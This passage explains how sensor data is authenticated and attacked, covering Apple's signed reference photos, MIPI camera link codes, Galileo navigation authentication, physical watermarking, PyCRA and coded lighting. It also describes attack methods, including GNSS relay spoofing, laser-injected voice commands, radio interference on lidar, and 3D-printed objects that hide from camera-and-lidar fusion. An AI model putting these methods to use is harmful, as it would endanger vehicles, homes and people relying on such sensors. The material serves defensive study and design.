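Apple has moved the software in this process from the phone to the servers. In a passage quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), it argues that this software is easier to trust because experts can examine the code that develops the negative. Some developers objected, according to InfoQ, that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. The design also makes Apple's signing service an unusually valuable target, because every reference image has the same Apple signature, whereas an attacker who compromises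 one phone can misuse at most that phone's keys.

As a second defence, an AI model on the servers scores whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of Apple's sensors. Apple keeps the model's workings secret, which Gregory considers defensible because publishing them would help attackers. If the pictures from one sensor drift too far from what such a sensor should produce, Apple can revoke them all. Like other forensic detectors, the model can accept fake data or reject genuine data, so an honest photographer with a damaged sensor could in principle lose their pictures' credentials.

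Apple can revoke a single photograph or everything from one sensor because it keeps a private record of which sensor took which photograph, according to the passage quoted in Schneier's *Apple's Verified Photography System* (2026). An iPhone checks a photograph against a list stored on the phone, so the check doesn't reveal which photograph the user is viewing. This is close to the method that Golaszewski and colleagues wanted C2PA to allow. If a Pixel 10 is compromised, Google can't list all the certificates it issued to that phone, a problem that Apple's private record avoids.

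(Schneier's own summary says that the system can verify that several pictures came from the same iPhone. Apple's paper lists the opposite as a core requirement: an outside observer must not be able to tell.)

A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that someone could abuse revocation to discredit a journalist's photographs, by compromising the journalist's phone so that Apple revokes everything the phone had recorded. Apple could limit the damage by revoking only the forgeries, but it would need a way to identify them.

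Few pictures will have this protection for now. Reference mode is opt-in and works only with the main camera of the two iPhone 18 Pro models. Apple (2026) said the feature would not be available in China at launch because of regulatory requirements. Phones in the European Union could not take reference images at launch either, though people there could develop and view them. An insurer that accepted only reference images would therefore turn away nearly all its customers.

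The reference image is also separate from the ordinary photograph, which the user can still edit. Comparing the two reveals any edit, but an AI system that receives only the edited photograph has nothing to compare it with. The negative may also be gone by the time a dispute arises. Gregory writes that after development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the user restores it.

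### Authenticated cameras in vehicles

A car has a simpler problem than a photographer because it doesn't need to convince strangers. Its computer only has to know that the frames it is about to act on came from its own cameras. A message authentication code (MAC) can show this with much less computation than a digital signature. The sensor and the processor share a secret key *k*. For each piece of data *m*, the sensor computes

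*t* = MAC(*k*, *m*)

and sends *t* along with the data. The processor performs the same calculation on the data it receives and rejects the data if the result differs from *t*. Because both chips have the key, either of them could have produced the code. A recording with valid codes would therefore be weaker evidence in court than a signed one.

The MIPI Alliance, the industry group responsible for the unprotected camera link that Jang describes, has published specifications that add these codes. Its *MIPI Camera Security Framework* was designed first for cars, but other machines with the same kind of link can use it. The components authenticate themselves and set up a secure session before the protected video starts. The codes then cover the data from the sensor chip to the processor chip, so the carmaker doesn't have to trust the cables and relay chips in between.

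If each session has a new key, footage recorded in an earlier session won't pass the check. In the office corridor, this would stop a burglar who cuts into the camera's cable and plays last night's recording, but not one who holds a screen playing it in front of the lens.

The codes take up little bandwidth. A camera that sends 30 frames per second, each with 3,840 × 2,160 pixels of 12 bits, produces about 3 gigabits per second. One 128-bit code per row would add less than 0.3%. One code per frame would add almost nothing, but the processor might have to wait for the whole frame before it could verify the top row. That wait could be up to a thirtieth of a second, during which a car travelling at 108 km/h covers a metre.

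The computation is a harder problem, because the sensor has to process all this data within strict limits on power and heat. *New Camera Security Framework Addresses Security Requirements* (Hawkes and Wietfeldt, 2025) therefore recommends techniques such as partial protection, in which the level of protection depends on how critical each part of a frame is. At the lowest level, the framework applies no integrity protection, and designers can change the level from frame to frame. A car can therefore use the framework and still fail to detect a changed pixel, and an attacker who knew which parts of the frame had no codes could alter only those.

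An attacker might also send commands to the camera instead of altering the pictures, for example to overexpose every frame. The original specifications for picture data didn't cover these commands. The MIPI Alliance released a specification that does in December 2025, according to its *What's New in MIPI Security*. The Alliance also planned an optional mode that halves the exchanges needed to set up a session, so that a car's cameras can start sending protected video sooner after the driver switches the car on.

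Only MIPI Alliance members can obtain the security specifications, so independent researchers have difficulty examining them as thoroughly as Golaszewski and colleagues examined C2PA, whose specification is public.

### Authenticated satellite navigation

Cars and drones also rely on satellite signals that the vehicles' makers don't control. Each navigation satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive, multiplies this by the speed of light to get the distance, and calculates its position from the distances to at least four satellites. Anyone who can imitate the signals can make the receiver report a false position, an attack called spoofing.

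Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, now lets receivers check the broadcast data. The service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational on 24 July 2025 after a public test phase of more than three and a half years, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*. European Commission (2025) material describes the addition as a digital signature. More precisely, Galileo signs one key in the conventional way and authenticates the data with message authentication codes, whose keys it reveals only afterwards:

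1. Galileo's operators choose a random key and hash it repeatedly to make a long chain, in which each key is the hash of the next: *K*_(i−1) = *H*(*K_i*). They sign the key at the start of the chain.
2. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data with a code computed from a key that Galileo has not yet released.
3. About 30 seconds later, the satellite broadcasts that key.
4. The receiver hashes the key to confirm that it belongs to the chain, then uses it to check the code it received earlier.

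The hash function works in only one direction, so nobody can calculate the next key from the keys already released. Once a key is released, a forger can use it to produce correct codes, but receivers reject codes that arrive after the release. Each receiver therefore needs its own clock, though not a very accurate one.

Rodrigo da Costa, who heads the EU agency for the space programme, said that OSNMA increases assurance that the data comes from Galileo and that nobody has modified it (quoted in the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection*). A receiver can still compute a false position from such data. An attacker can record the real signals and rebroadcast them a few microseconds later. The data is unchanged, and the delay is far too short for the receiver's clock check to catch. But the receiver measures distance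 by arrival time, and the signal travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a three-microsecond delay makes a satellite seem about 900 metres farther away.

If the attacker delays all the signals equally, the receiver calculates the position of the attacker's antenna and sets its clock slightly slow. With more elaborate equipment, the attacker can delay the satellites' signals by different amounts and make the receiver calculate a different position.

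Galileo is preparing a second service for this part of the problem. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes it as authentication "at ranging level", meaning it covers the signal the receiver uses to measure distance. This should make it much harder to construct a false signal in advance, but it doesn't necessarily stop an attacker from relaying the real signal with a delay, because the relayed signal has the same authenticated content.

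The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts OSNMA to uses that don't affect the safety of human life, unless certified or legally approved systems complement it. A self-driving car therefore can't rely on it alone. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that Galileo's operators plan to authenticate more of Galileo's data and to broadcast authentication information for GPS, the American system.

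### Photographing a screen

Recapture exploits a similar gap in cameras. If someone uses Reference mode to photograph the monitor showing the flooded street, every signature and timestamp will be correct. The model that scores the raw data may not detect this, since the data came from an Apple sensor.

InfoQ reports that developers raised this objection soon after Apple published the design. Gregory notes that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether the fraud analysis looks for photographs of screens, although specialised camera apps have done so for a while. If the analysis does, it has to rely on clues such as glare or the screen's pixel grid, and a careful photograph of a good monitor may show few of them.

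With a paid licence, supported Sony cameras add a C2PA signature to each still picture and store depth information recorded at the moment of exposure. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* uses the depth information to verify that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen. Sony had offered the system to news organisations since 2023 and opened it to individual photographers, who can publish the result as a web report, on 2 December 2026. Video checks are still limited to news organisations.

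The system may be unable to reach a verdict in some conditions, writes Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. Optics suggests one likely condition. A camera with a single lens can estimate depth by comparing the light that enters on the left side of the lens with the light that enters on the right, much as a person compares the views from two eyes. For two points at distances *D*₁ and *D*₂, the difference in position between the two views is about

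*f* × *b* × (1/*D*₁ − 1/*D*₂)

where *f* is the focal length and *b* is the distance between the two viewpoints within the lens. Suppose *f* is 50 mm and *b* is 10 mm. A nose at 2 metres and an ear at 2.2 metres then differ by 0.023 mm, or between four and five pixels if each pixel is 0.005 mm wide. Two houses at 50 and 55 metres differ by less than a fifth of a pixel. A camera that used this method could easily distinguish a face from a photograph of a face, but it might not be able to distinguish a distant street from a large, distant picture of one.

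Some legitimate subjects are also flat, including paintings, walls, printed pages and the identity documents that banks ask customers to photograph. A depth check can support a claim that the camera was pointed at a street or a damaged car, but it is little help in deciding whether a document is an original or a printed copy.

When the check works, a forger can't simply show the camera a generated picture. They have to build a model, use props or persuade people to act out the event. That takes more work than writing a prompt, but people staged photographs long before generative AI. Sony says its service verifies how a photograph was made, not whether claims about its content are true.

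### Signals that aren't a scene

An attacker doesn't need a convincing scene if the sensor responds to some other kind of energy. In *Light Commands* (2020), Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues aimed lasers at the microphones of smart speakers, phones and tablets. They made the brightness of the laser follow the sound wave of a spoken command:

*I*(*t*) = *I*₀ (1 + *a s*(*t*))

Here *I*₀ is the laser's average brightness, *s*(*t*) is the sound wave, which varies between −1 and 1, and *a* sets how much the brightness varies. The microphones responded to changes in light much as they do to changes in air pressure, so their output contained the command.

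The attack worked from up to 110 metres away and from one building to another. Many of the devices didn't properly check who was giving the command, so the researchers could open garage doors and smart-locked front doors, and unlock and start cars linked to the victim's account. If the microphones had signed their recordings, the signatures would have been valid.

An attacker can fool a camera even more easily, because cameras are supposed to respond to light. *GhostImage* used a projector to send light into a camera's lens, where internal reflections formed patterns that a classifier misclassified as objects. Signing the image at the sensor wouldn't reveal the attack, because the sensor receives the projected light together with the light from the scene.

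Whether a sensor's authentication code can reveal radio interference depends on where the interference enters. If it changes the data in the camera's cable, after the sensor has computed the code, the code no longer matches and the processor can reject the frame. In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2022), Köhler, Baker and Martinovic used radio signals to change a picture before the camera had digitized it. Any code computed afterwards would cover the altered picture, so it would still match.

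| Attack | Where the false signal enters | Would a code or signature from the sensor reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop in place of the camera | Link to the processor | Yes |
| Interference that changes data in the cable | Link to the processor | Yes, if the code covers that data |
| Interference before the readings become numbers | Sensor's circuits | No |
| Laser aimed at a microphone | Sensor | No |
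| Light projected into the lens | Lens | No |
| Photograph of a screen | Scene | No |

A "yes" in the table means only that the system can notice the problem. If an attacker's interference ruins every frame, a car that rejects them all avoids being deceived but has no view from that camera.

Researchers have since extended these attacks to other sensors. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and attackers usually deceive it by sending false pulses. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2025), Jin, Jiang and colleagues used radio interference instead, and could add false points to the lidar's picture of its surroundings, remove real ones, or make the lidar switch off. A design that protects a sensor only against the kind of signal it was built to measure can therefore miss an attack through its electronics.

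These attacks are limited in practice because a laser needs a clear line to the microphone, and radio interference usually has to come from nearby and suit the particular device. In contrast, someone who attacks a bank's face check with a virtual camera can do it from another country and repeat it thousands of times at almost no cost. Authenticated sensors can therefore stop the attacks that are easiest to repeat, even though they can't stop someone from aiming a laser at a microphone.

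Fu and Xu's *Risks of Trusting the Physics of Sensors* (2018) describes the more general problem of "transduction attacks", which exploit the physics of a sensor to manipulate its output. Sound at the right frequency can make an accelerometer register movement while the device lies still. Software usually treats such a reading as a fact about the world, although it is only the voltage that the sensor produced. Encrypting or signing the reading doesn't correct the error, which arises before there is any data to protect.

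A cover that blocks light but lets sound through makes the laser attack harder, and shielding weakens radio interference. But each measure works only against particular kinds of energy, which the designer has to know about in advance. Fu and Xu therefore argue that engineers should build systems that can tolerate an untrustworthy sensor, instead of trying to secure each component separately.

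## Comparing sensors and testing them actively

A system can tolerate an untrustworthy sensor if other sensors measure the same thing. Suppose three sensors measure a robot's distance from a wall as 40.1, 39.9 and 12.0 metres. The robot can take the middle value, 39.9, and ignore the 12.0. Averaging would be a mistake, because it gives 30.7 metres, and an attacker who controls one sensor could move the average as far as they liked.

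Taking the middle of three readings fails if the attacker controls two sensors and makes them agree. If the wall is 40 metres away and the readings are 12.1, 12.0 and 40.0, the middle value is 12.1, and the robot discards the only correct reading. The robot could get the same three readings if the wall were 12 metres away and one sensor were wrong, so it can't tell the two cases apart from the readings alone. The robot's designer therefore has to assume in advance how many sensors an attacker can control. With only two sensors, the robot could notice a disagreement but not tell which reading was false.

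### How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

A system can also check sensors that measure different things against each other, because the quantities are physically related. If a car's wheel sensors measure 50 km/h, its satellite receiver should show the car moving about 14 metres each second.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many corrupted sensors such a system can tolerate. They model it with two equations:

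*x*(*t*+1) = *A x*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *C x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

The state *x* lists the numbers that describe the system at one moment, such as its position and speed. The matrix *A* determines how the state changes from one step to the next, and *C* determines what each sensor measures. The vector *e* contains the attacker's changes to the readings *y* and is zero for every sensor the attacker doesn't control.

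A system is observable if its sensors' readings over time are enough to work out its state. For example, a cart rolling along a track at constant speed is observable with one position sensor, because two position readings also reveal its speed. It isn't observable with only a speed sensor, because the readings would be the same wherever the cart started.

*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) states the general result that a receiver can work out the true state despite *s* corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after the removal of any 2*s* sensors. If the cart has three position sensors and two speed sensors, removing any two leaves at least one position sensor, so the cart can tolerate one corrupted sensor. It can't tolerate two, because removing four might leave only a speed sensor. A cart with five position sensors could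 tolerate two.

The factor of two arises because the attacker can make two states look identical. Suppose states *a* and *b* would produce different readings on only 2*s* sensors. If the true state is *a*, the attacker can make half of those sensors report their readings for *b*. If the true state is *b*, the attacker can make the other half report their readings for *a*. The receiver gets the same data in both cases, so no calculation can tell the states apart. If more than 2*s* sensors respond differently, the attacker doesn't control enough of them to do this.

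Therefore, no system can tolerate the corruption of half its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that for almost all combinations of *A* and *C*, the system can tolerate any number of corrupted sensors below half, so up to two out of five. The cart with three position sensors and two speed sensors is an exception, because its speed sensors give no information about position. Exceptions like this may be common in practice, since engineers often choose sensors that measure only one thing.

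Fawzi and colleagues also show that a controller can often remove this weakness by changing how the system moves. Suppose a controller pushes the cart back towards the middle of the track with a force proportional to its distance from the middle. The cart's speed then changes in a way that depends on its position, so even a speed sensor eventually reveals both speed and position, and the system can tolerate two corrupted sensors out of five. But the controller needs readings that the attacker can't alter.

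The theorem allows the attacker to send any values, but it assumes that the attacker controls at most *s* sensors, and the same ones throughout. It also assumes that the other sensors have no noise and that the receiver has the exact values of *A* and *C*. Real sensors do have noise, so an attacker who changes a distance from 40.0 to 40.2 metres may go unnoticed. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) uses the same idea of removing sensors to guarantee the performance of a detection algorithm for noisy systems.

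Even when the data determine the true state, finding it can take too long. The best possible method looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that could explain the readings, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for large systems. Among 100 sensors, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of 20. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose minimising the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors that disagree. For three readings of the same distance, this method gives the middle value. It is much faster to compute, although it may tolerate fewer corrupted sensors.

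### One object that deceives a camera and a lidar

Designers of self-driving cars combine different kinds of sensors to try to limit how many one attack can corrupt. A sticker changes what a camera records but not the shape that a lidar measures. If separate attacks on the camera and the lidar each succeed one time in ten, and their successes are independent, both will succeed together only one time in 100. But if a single object deceives both sensors whenever it deceives either, the chance of deceiving both is still one in ten.

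Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) built such an object in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. They started with a computer model of an ordinary item, such as a traffic cone, and slightly moved points on its surface. They simulated how each change would affect the camera image and the lidar measurements, and kept adjusting the shape until the driving software overlooked the object in both. The result looked like a worn or damaged cone.

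They tested three types of object, each in 100 recorded driving scenes, against the perception software of two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. The objects went undetected more than 91% of the time. In tests with a real lidar, a 3D-printed version went undetected in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature test with both a camera and a lidar, it went undetected by both at 85% to 90% of the positions tried. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

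The attacker in these tests knew exactly how the victim's software worked. Objects designed to attack one fusion algorithm worked against another about 75% of the time on average, so keeping the software secret would have given only limited protection. The tests are also several years old, and newer software may respond differently.

Both sensors recorded the cone correctly, and the software misread both recordings. A signature or authentication code from each sensor would therefore have been valid. In terms of the 2*s* theorem, the attacker corrupted both sensors, so its guarantee does not apply.

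More recent research suggests that this problem extends beyond a single cone. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception published from 2019 to 2025. Only a few examined systems that combine sensors, so there is little evidence about how well such systems resist attack. One of those few used objects that interfered with camera, lidar and radar at the same time.

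Another study exploited a common rule for matching the sensors' results. The rule projects each object that the lidar detects onto the camera image, and accepts it if it overlaps enough with an object that the camera detected. But an ordinary camera image shows an object's direction much better than its distance. An attacker can add false lidar points along the line of sight to a real car, nearer or farther than the car. The false object then overlaps with the real car in the image, so the two sensors appear to agree.

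Khan and colleagues also simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false lidar signals. The attack created phantom objects that the fused system accepted with high confidence. They conclude that attackers can exploit the redundancy meant to make vehicles safe. Their simulation shows that such an attack is conceivable, but not that anyone could coordinate it against a moving car. The review also leaves out drones and other robots, which often have simpler sensor systems. A drone that relies on a satellite receiver and motion sensors may be able to check a false position only against its own estimate of how far it has flown.

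The effect of redundancy also depends on what the vehicle does when its sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either the camera or the lidar reports an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by deceiving one sensor but has to deceive both to cause a collision. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, deceiving either sensor is enough to hide one. Cao and colleagues attacked both sensors so that no such rule would prevent a collision.

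### Adding a secret signal to the controls

An attacker who knows in advance what the system expects can prepare false readings that agree with each other. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that analysing the readings alone can fail against an attacker who knows how the system behaves and controls some of its inputs and outputs. They propose active detection, in which the defender deliberately influences the system, since an unpredictable influence is hard to prepare for.

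Replay attacks show the advantage of active testing most clearly. Bruno Sinopoli described an industrial version in a talk at CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*. The attacker sabotages a plant while replaying normal sensor readings from when the plant was running steadily.

In 2009, Yilin Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defence now called physical watermarking. Unlike the watermark in a picture file, this one is in the physical process. The controller adds a small, secret, random signal *w* to its normal command *u*₀:

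*u*(*t*) = *u*₀(*t*) + *w*(*t*)

In a heated tank, *w* might turn the heater up or down slightly at each step. The controller knows what it did, so it can predict how the temperature should respond. The difference between the actual reading and the prediction is the residual:

*r*(*t*) = *y*(*t*) − *ŷ*(*t*)

Noise makes the residual vary even when nothing is wrong. If it normally has a standard deviation of *σ*, the controller can add up the last *n* squared residuals:

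*g* = Σ *r*(*t*)² / *σ*²

This is a chi-squared statistic. It averages *n* in normal operation, and the controller raises an alarm if *g* exceeds a threshold. (With several sensors, the formula uses the covariance matrix of the residuals, much as the Mahalanobis distance does.)

During a replay, the readings contain the effects of the old random signal, while the prediction contains the effects of the new one. Suppose each change in the heater affects only the next reading, and changes the temperature by *b* times the size of the change. If *w* has a standard deviation of *σ_w*, the average of *g* rises from *n* to

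*n* (1 + 2*b*² *σ_w*² / *σ*²)

The 2 is there because the old signal and the new one both contribute. In this simple model, a threshold with a false positive rate of 5% gives the following detection rates:

| Effect of the secret signal on the temperature, compared with the noise | Detection rate, 10 readings | Detection rate, 100 readings | Variance it adds to the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
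| No signal | 5% | 5% | none |
| Half as large | 27% | 89% | 0.25 *σ*² |
| Equally large | 81% | nearly 100% | *σ*² |

A stronger signal reveals a replay sooner but makes the temperature less steady, and the controller's job is to keep it steady. Doubling the signal quadruples the variance it adds. The controllers that Mo and Sinopoli worked with minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. The signal increases that sum all the time, even if nobody ever attacks the plant.

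Later designs try to reduce the loss in control performance. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) calculates the signal that gives the best trade-off between control and detection. If the operator doesn't know the system's parameters, the method approaches that signal gradually while the system runs. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) adds a randomly delayed version of the controller's own state estimate instead of independent noise. The paper describes this as promising for improving both detection and control, although the method is much harder to analyse.

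Physical watermarking is weaker against an attacker who does more than replay a recording. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* shows that Mo and Sinopoli's detector catches attackers who eavesdrop on a system but misses those who also work out how the system behaves. An attacker who can read the commands to the heater can see the random changes and, knowing how the tank responds, calculate false readings that contain the right response. Encrypting the commands would make this harder, unless the attacker has broken into the controller and can read the secret signal there.

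A robot could apply the same idea by turning its camera through a small random angle and checking that the picture shifts accordingly. Replayed footage would fail the test, but an attacker who knew the angle and could render a convincing scene quickly enough would pass.

### Silencing a sensor's own signal

Lidar, radar and ultrasonic rangefinders send out a signal and measure what comes back. These active sensors can test for an attacker by briefly pausing their signal, which doesn't disturb anything else. If a signal still arrives, something other than an echo must have produced it.

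Shoukry, Martin and colleagues developed PyCRA, a system based on this test, which they first presented in 2015 and describe in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016). One of their examples is the sensor that measures wheel speed for a car's anti-lock brakes. In a simulation, an attacker made one rear wheel appear to turn more slowly than it did while the car braked on ice, and the car skidded off the road.

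If *A*(*t*) is the signal that the sensor normally sends, PyCRA sends

*B*(*t*) = *u*(*t*) *A*(*t*)

where *u*(*t*) is usually 1 and drops to 0 for a few milliseconds at random moments. A careless attacker continues transmitting during the silence, and the sensor detects the false signal immediately. A careful attacker monitors the sensor and stops transmitting when the sensor does. But electronics can't stop instantly, and the attacker can't prepare for a silence that comes at random.

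The sensor's own signal doesn't stop instantly either. In an example that Shoukry and colleagues give, the attacker's signal takes 2 milliseconds to fade and the sensor's takes about 15 times as long. If PyCRA waited for the sensor's own signal to disappear, the attacker's would already be gone. PyCRA therefore uses a model of the sensor to predict how its signal should fade, and subtracts the prediction *ŷ* from the measurement *y*. It then averages the squared differences over *T* measurements:

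*g* = (1/*T*) Σ (*y*(*t*) − *ŷ*(*t*))²

If *g* exceeds a threshold based on the sensor's noise, PyCRA reports an attack. In the example, the attacker's fading signal was enough to trigger an alarm.

The silence can also help recover the true reading. A toothed ring on the wheel produces a regular wave whose frequency depends on the wheel's speed. If the sensor receives waves of 50 and 120 cycles per second, either could come from the ring. During the silence, the ring's wave fades as predicted, so if the 120-cycle wave fades differently, it must come from the attacker. The sensor can then discard it and calculate the wheel's speed from the 50-cycle wave.

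An attacker also has to notice when the silence ends, because transmitting too early reveals the attack. PyCRA makes this harder by restarting at low power. If the signal returns at a third of its usual strength, the attacker needs nine times as long to distinguish it from noise with the same confidence. An attacker who guesses wrongly 1% of the time has at least a 63% chance of being caught within 100 silences.

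Shoukry and colleagues built a wheel sensor with PyCRA around a toothed ring from a Mazda RX-7 and used another coil to attack it. Their guarantees assume that the attacker can't reach the sensor's hardware or software, can't tamper with the object being measured, and has equipment with some unavoidable delay. The delay has to be long enough for the sensor to detect. A sensor that takes one reading per millisecond could miss a false signal that fades in a tenth of a millisecond.

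An attacker who sends no signal of their own can evade the test. A mirror in front of a lidar reflects the lidar's own pulses, so it returns nothing when the lidar pauses, just as a wall would. The method also doesn't work for an ordinary camera or microphone, because neither sends out a signal that it could pause.

### Hiding a code in the light

Someone who controls a room's lighting can supply the test signal that a camera lacks. *Noise-Coded Illumination* (Michael, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes lamps that flicker very slightly according to a secret code. Any camera that films the room also records the code. The method suits speeches and interviews, where the organiser controls the lights but not the audience's phones.

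For one pixel, the brightness at time *t* is

*y*(*t*) = (*l* + *c*(*t*)) *r* + *n*(*t*)

where *l* is the lamp's average brightness, *c* is the code, *r* is the share of the lamp's light that reaches the camera from that point, and *n* is noise. An analyst who knows the code can estimate *r* by multiplying each frame's brightness by the code, adding up the results, and dividing by the sum of the squared code values:

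*r* ≈ Σ *c*(*t*) *y*(*t*) / Σ *c*(*t*)²

Suppose the code for four frames is +1, −1, −1, +1, and a pixel on a real wall has brightness 102, 98, 98 and 102. The estimate is (102 − 98 − 98 + 102)/4 = 2. If a pixel on a pasted object stays at 100, the estimate is (100 − 100 − 100 + 100)/4 = 0. Repeating this for every pixel produces a "code image", which shows the scene as if only the coded lamp were on, with most pasted objects appearing black.

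Real codes look like random noise and need many more frames. Their frequencies lie between 2 and 9 cycles per second, slow enough for a camera recording 24 frames per second to capture, but fast enough not to trigger its automatic exposure. Michael and colleagues also made the flicker weakest at the frequencies that people notice most easily. More than 100 people at one public event did not notice it.

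Several lamps can have different codes, and each lamp produces its own code image showing the shadows from its light. When the researchers edited a stuffed animal into a video of a meeting, the code images lacked the shadows it should have cast.

The code also records when each frame was filmed. In an unedited video, plotting each frame's position against its time in the code gives an unbroken line. A cut makes the line jump by the length of the missing time, and a change of speed alters its slope. In one staged interview, the researchers replaced a guest's answers with remarks from an earlier sound check, making the guest seem to support fake political videos. The code showed that the guest had given each answer before the interviewer asked the question.

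If the office corridor's lights carried such a code, replayed footage would contain last night's code instead of tonight's. The check would work even if the burglar held a screen in front of the lens, although a little of tonight's light might reflect off the screen.

The method has weaknesses. A real object can look black in a code image if it is dark, so an analyst has to compare the code image with the ordinary video. Sunlight, movement and heavy compression all make the code harder to recover. They affect the code images much more than the timing, because an analyst can use every pixel at once to recover the timing. Michael and colleagues also found it especially difficult to detect edits that change only how much light a surface reflects, such as edits to its colour or pattern.

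Michael and colleagues tested several attacks by people who knew about the method but not the code, and most left visible errors. If the code leaks, a forger still has to work out how the false object would look under each lamp separately. This is harder than faking an ordinary video, but generators that learn to relight scenes accurately could make it easier.

*Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures* (2025) describes a related system, VeriLight, which imperceptibly changes the light at a speech to put signatures into every genuine recording. The people filming don't have to sign anything themselves.

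### Why these tests don't work on a stranger's file

Each of these methods requires the defender to control a second sensor, the heater, the lidar's pulses or the lamps during the recording. An insurer that receives a photograph of a dented car can't use them, because it is too late to add a second camera or change the lighting in the car park.

A coded lamp comes closest to an exception, because the holder of the code can check a video years later without knowing who filmed it. But someone must have installed the lamp before the event, and a missing code shows little unless the video was supposedly filmed in a room with coded lamps.

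Instead of accepting a file, the insurer can sometimes ask the customer to start a video call, walk around the car, and switch on whichever indicator light the insurer names. A video prepared beforehand would fail because the customer couldn't know which light the insurer would choose, but one generated or altered during the call might pass. Some attackers who used virtual cameras against the face checks were already swapping faces in real time, so an unpredictable request works only while faking the response takes longer than the insurer allows.

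## Combining the evidence and deciding who judges

An insurer may have an unsigned photograph of a dented car, a forensic detector that flagged it, and a customer whose account of the accident fits the picture. None of these settles whether the photograph is genuine, but each should change the insurer's estimate. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds of tampering after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

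The odds of tampering are the probability that an input was tampered with divided by the probability that it is genuine. The likelihood ratio is the share of tampered inputs that show the evidence divided by the share of genuine inputs that do. For a detector's alarm, this ratio is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate.

### Rare attacks and frequent alarms

Suppose a system receives a million inputs and attackers have tampered with 100 of them. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate flags 95 of the tampered inputs and 49,995 of the 999,900 genuine ones. Only 95 of the 50,090 flagged inputs, or 0.19%, were tampered with.

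Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds of tampering start at 1 to 9,999, and an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 95%/5% = 19, which raises them to 19 to 9,999. The alarm is real evidence, but tampering was so unlikely beforehand that it remains unlikely. The same detector looks far better where attacks are common:

| Share of inputs tampered with | Share of alarms that are right | Tampered inputs among those that pass |
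|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.19% | about 1 in 190,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | about 1 in 1,900 |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | about 1 in 170 |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 1 in 20 |

Many published tests use collections in which at least half the files are fake, so their results resemble the bottom row. In the top row, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one genuine input in 10,500, for half of the alarms to be right.

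Operators rarely know what share of their inputs has been tampered with. Counting the forgeries that staff have caught underestimates it, and the share can jump once attackers learn that a system is easy to fool.

The detector is useful even in the top row, because it narrows a million inputs to about 50,000 for a second check. If the inputs are customers' photographs, the system could ask each flagged customer to join a video call and follow an unpredictable request. If 90% of the forgers and 1% of the honest customers fail, about 86 forgers and 500 honest customers remain under suspicion. People could examine that many cases, about 15% of which would be forgeries.

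### What a missing signature is worth

The same arithmetic shows why an unsigned image is usually no cause for suspicion. Suppose 5% of genuine images carry a valid signature, and so do 0.1% of fakes, because a few forgers have compromised a signing device. Then 95% of genuine images and 99.9% of fakes lack a valid signature, so its absence multiplies the odds that an image is fake by 99.9/95, or about 1.05. If 95% of genuine images carried a valid signature, its absence would multiply the odds by 99.9/5, or about 20.

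| Genuine images with a valid signature | No valid signature: odds of a fake multiplied by | Valid signature: odds of a genuine image multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 50 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 300 |
| 95% | 20 | 950 |

If one in every 100 photographs an insurer receives is fake, a missing signature raises the probability that a photograph is fake from 1% to 1.05% in the top row and to 17% in the bottom row. So even if nearly all genuine photographs carried signatures, about five in six unsigned photographs would still be genuine.

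How much a missing signature counts against a picture depends on what share of genuine pictures from its claimed source arrive with one. If a customer says that a photograph came straight from a Pixel 10, which signs every JPEG it takes, and uploads it through an app that leaves files unchanged, a missing signature is suspicious. If the picture came through a messaging service that strips signatures, a missing signature means almost nothing.

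A signature can also be strong evidence against one kind of tampering and no evidence against another. Suppose the insurer's app receives 10,000 photographs, of which 9,700 are genuine, 200 were edited after capture and 100 are photographs of a screen. If 95% of the genuine photographs and 95% of the screen photographs have valid signatures, but only 0.1% of the edited ones do, the signed photographs will include 9,215 genuine ones, 95 of screens and probably no edited ones. The signature check removes the edited photographs but leaves the share of screen photographs at about 1%, and a single "probability of tampering" would hide that difference.

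### Checks that fail together

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the checks err independently. Two independent detectors, each with a ratio of 19, would have a combined ratio of 19 × 19 = 361 when both raise an alarm. But detectors trained on similar pictures are likely to make similar mistakes, such as flagging the same heavily compressed photographs.

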